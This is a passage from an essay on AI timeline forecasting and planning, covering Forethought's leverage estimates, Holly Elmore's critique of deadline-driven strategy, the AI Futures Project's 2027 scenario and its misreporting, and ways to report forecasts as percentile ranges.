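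The leverage is very hard to estimate. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that people concerned about AI will have more money, staff and knowledge if it arrives later. The community it describes has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight years of such growth would multiply the community's resources by between two and six, which could cancel a leverage of 3. However, there would probably be fewer neglected problems left to spend those resources on.

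Forethought's two authors also separately estimated how much more valuable a future without an AI takeover would be if AI automated its own research in 2035 instead of 2027. One estimated about 30% and the other about 50%, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Someone who wants to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much there as in the 2035 scenario. The authors describe many of their inputs as guesses and say they might have favoured 2027 if they had done the exercise on another day.

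They give different advice to different people. Experienced researchers who can start now should plan for early dates, and funders for dates nearer 2035, because spending large sums well takes time. People trying to improve the world after the transition should plan for later still. Ord likewise wants people to specialise. An employee of a leading AI company and a first-year student can hold the same forecast and reasonably make opposite choices, since only the employee can do much by 2028.

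### When a new date should change the plan

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people spend far too much time on timelines, and that a strategy is fragile if it changes with every new AI model. She has seen people drop projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. They were treating their median date for AI's arrival as a deadline, but AI may well arrive later, and a project does some good in every year before it does.

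The book example supports her point. Under the log-normal curve that fits Ord's near-term forecast, moving his median from 12 years to 10 raises the chance of AI within five years from about 21% to 26%, so the book keeps 74% of its value instead of 79%. That is a poor reason to abandon the manuscript, even though forecasters would consider a two-year change in the median important.

One person who replied to Elmore agreed that people plan too much around a single year, but said forecasts had helped persuade officials and others who hadn't yet taken AI seriously. Elmore may be right that a pause is worth demanding across a wide range of dates, but how a campaign should divide its money between this year's legislation and a ten-year effort to build public support depends on when AI is likely to arrive.

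A practical way to apply her advice is to work out, before updating the forecast, the probability at which the choice would change. A person whose choice changes at 25% can ignore a move from 35% to 45%, but should look carefully at a move from 22% to 28%. If no plausible forecast would change the choice, more work on the forecast won't improve the choice.

### How *AI 2027* became a prediction

A published forecast also affects the decisions of other people, who may remember only the year. The best-known case is the AI Futures Project's scenario, which kept its 2027 date even though Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication. One co-author later explained that redating a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work, and that 2027 still seemed plausible enough.

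On 27 January 2026, after newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had postponed its predictions, the group published a correction. It said that the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had wrongly implied that the group was once confident AI would reach some milestone in 2027. Several outlets had also attributed a date on the group's website to Kokotajlo, when the date came from Eli Lifland's inputs. The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. It changed the website and added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. It also wrote to each publication, but says that only one replied and that it denied any mistake.

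Some sympathetic readers thought the title had made the misunderstanding likely, and asked why the group hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030, between its members' medians. A defender compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone might list four months of steps for a job and still expect it to take six, because something unforeseen usually goes wrong. A step-by-step story leaves out most such delays, so it tends to finish before its author's median date.

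That explains the early date, but putting it in the title was still risky. Ord expects that if 2027 passes without dramatic change, many people will dismiss the forecasters and anyone associated with them. But a later year would have done less to warn people about an early arrival, which the group considered quite possible.

### Reporting a range

The simplest protection against misreading is to publish two or three percentiles instead of one year. Ord's forecast, for example, becomes a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2029, 50% by 2038 and 90% by about 2126. Readers can then see that 2038 is not a deadline, and that the forecast won't be refuted if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040.

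One reader of Ord's essay suggested stating a forecast by its 25%, 50% and 75% points. American universities publish the middle half of their applicants' test scores in a similar way, and teenagers and their parents seem to understand it. But the 25% to 75% range makes a forecast look more certain than the 10% to 90% range does. Another reader doubted that most of their friends would understand three numbers.

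For such listeners, Ord proposes saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. But one person may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%. Numbers don't entirely solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the term for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

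A forecast is more useful when it is stated in terms of the decision it bears on. A school board choosing a ten-year building plan can do more with "about a one-in-three chance that AI could do most office work before the new building is ten years old" than with a median of 2038. The board also needs to know how the forecaster arrived at the figure and whether they assumed that nobody would slow AI down.
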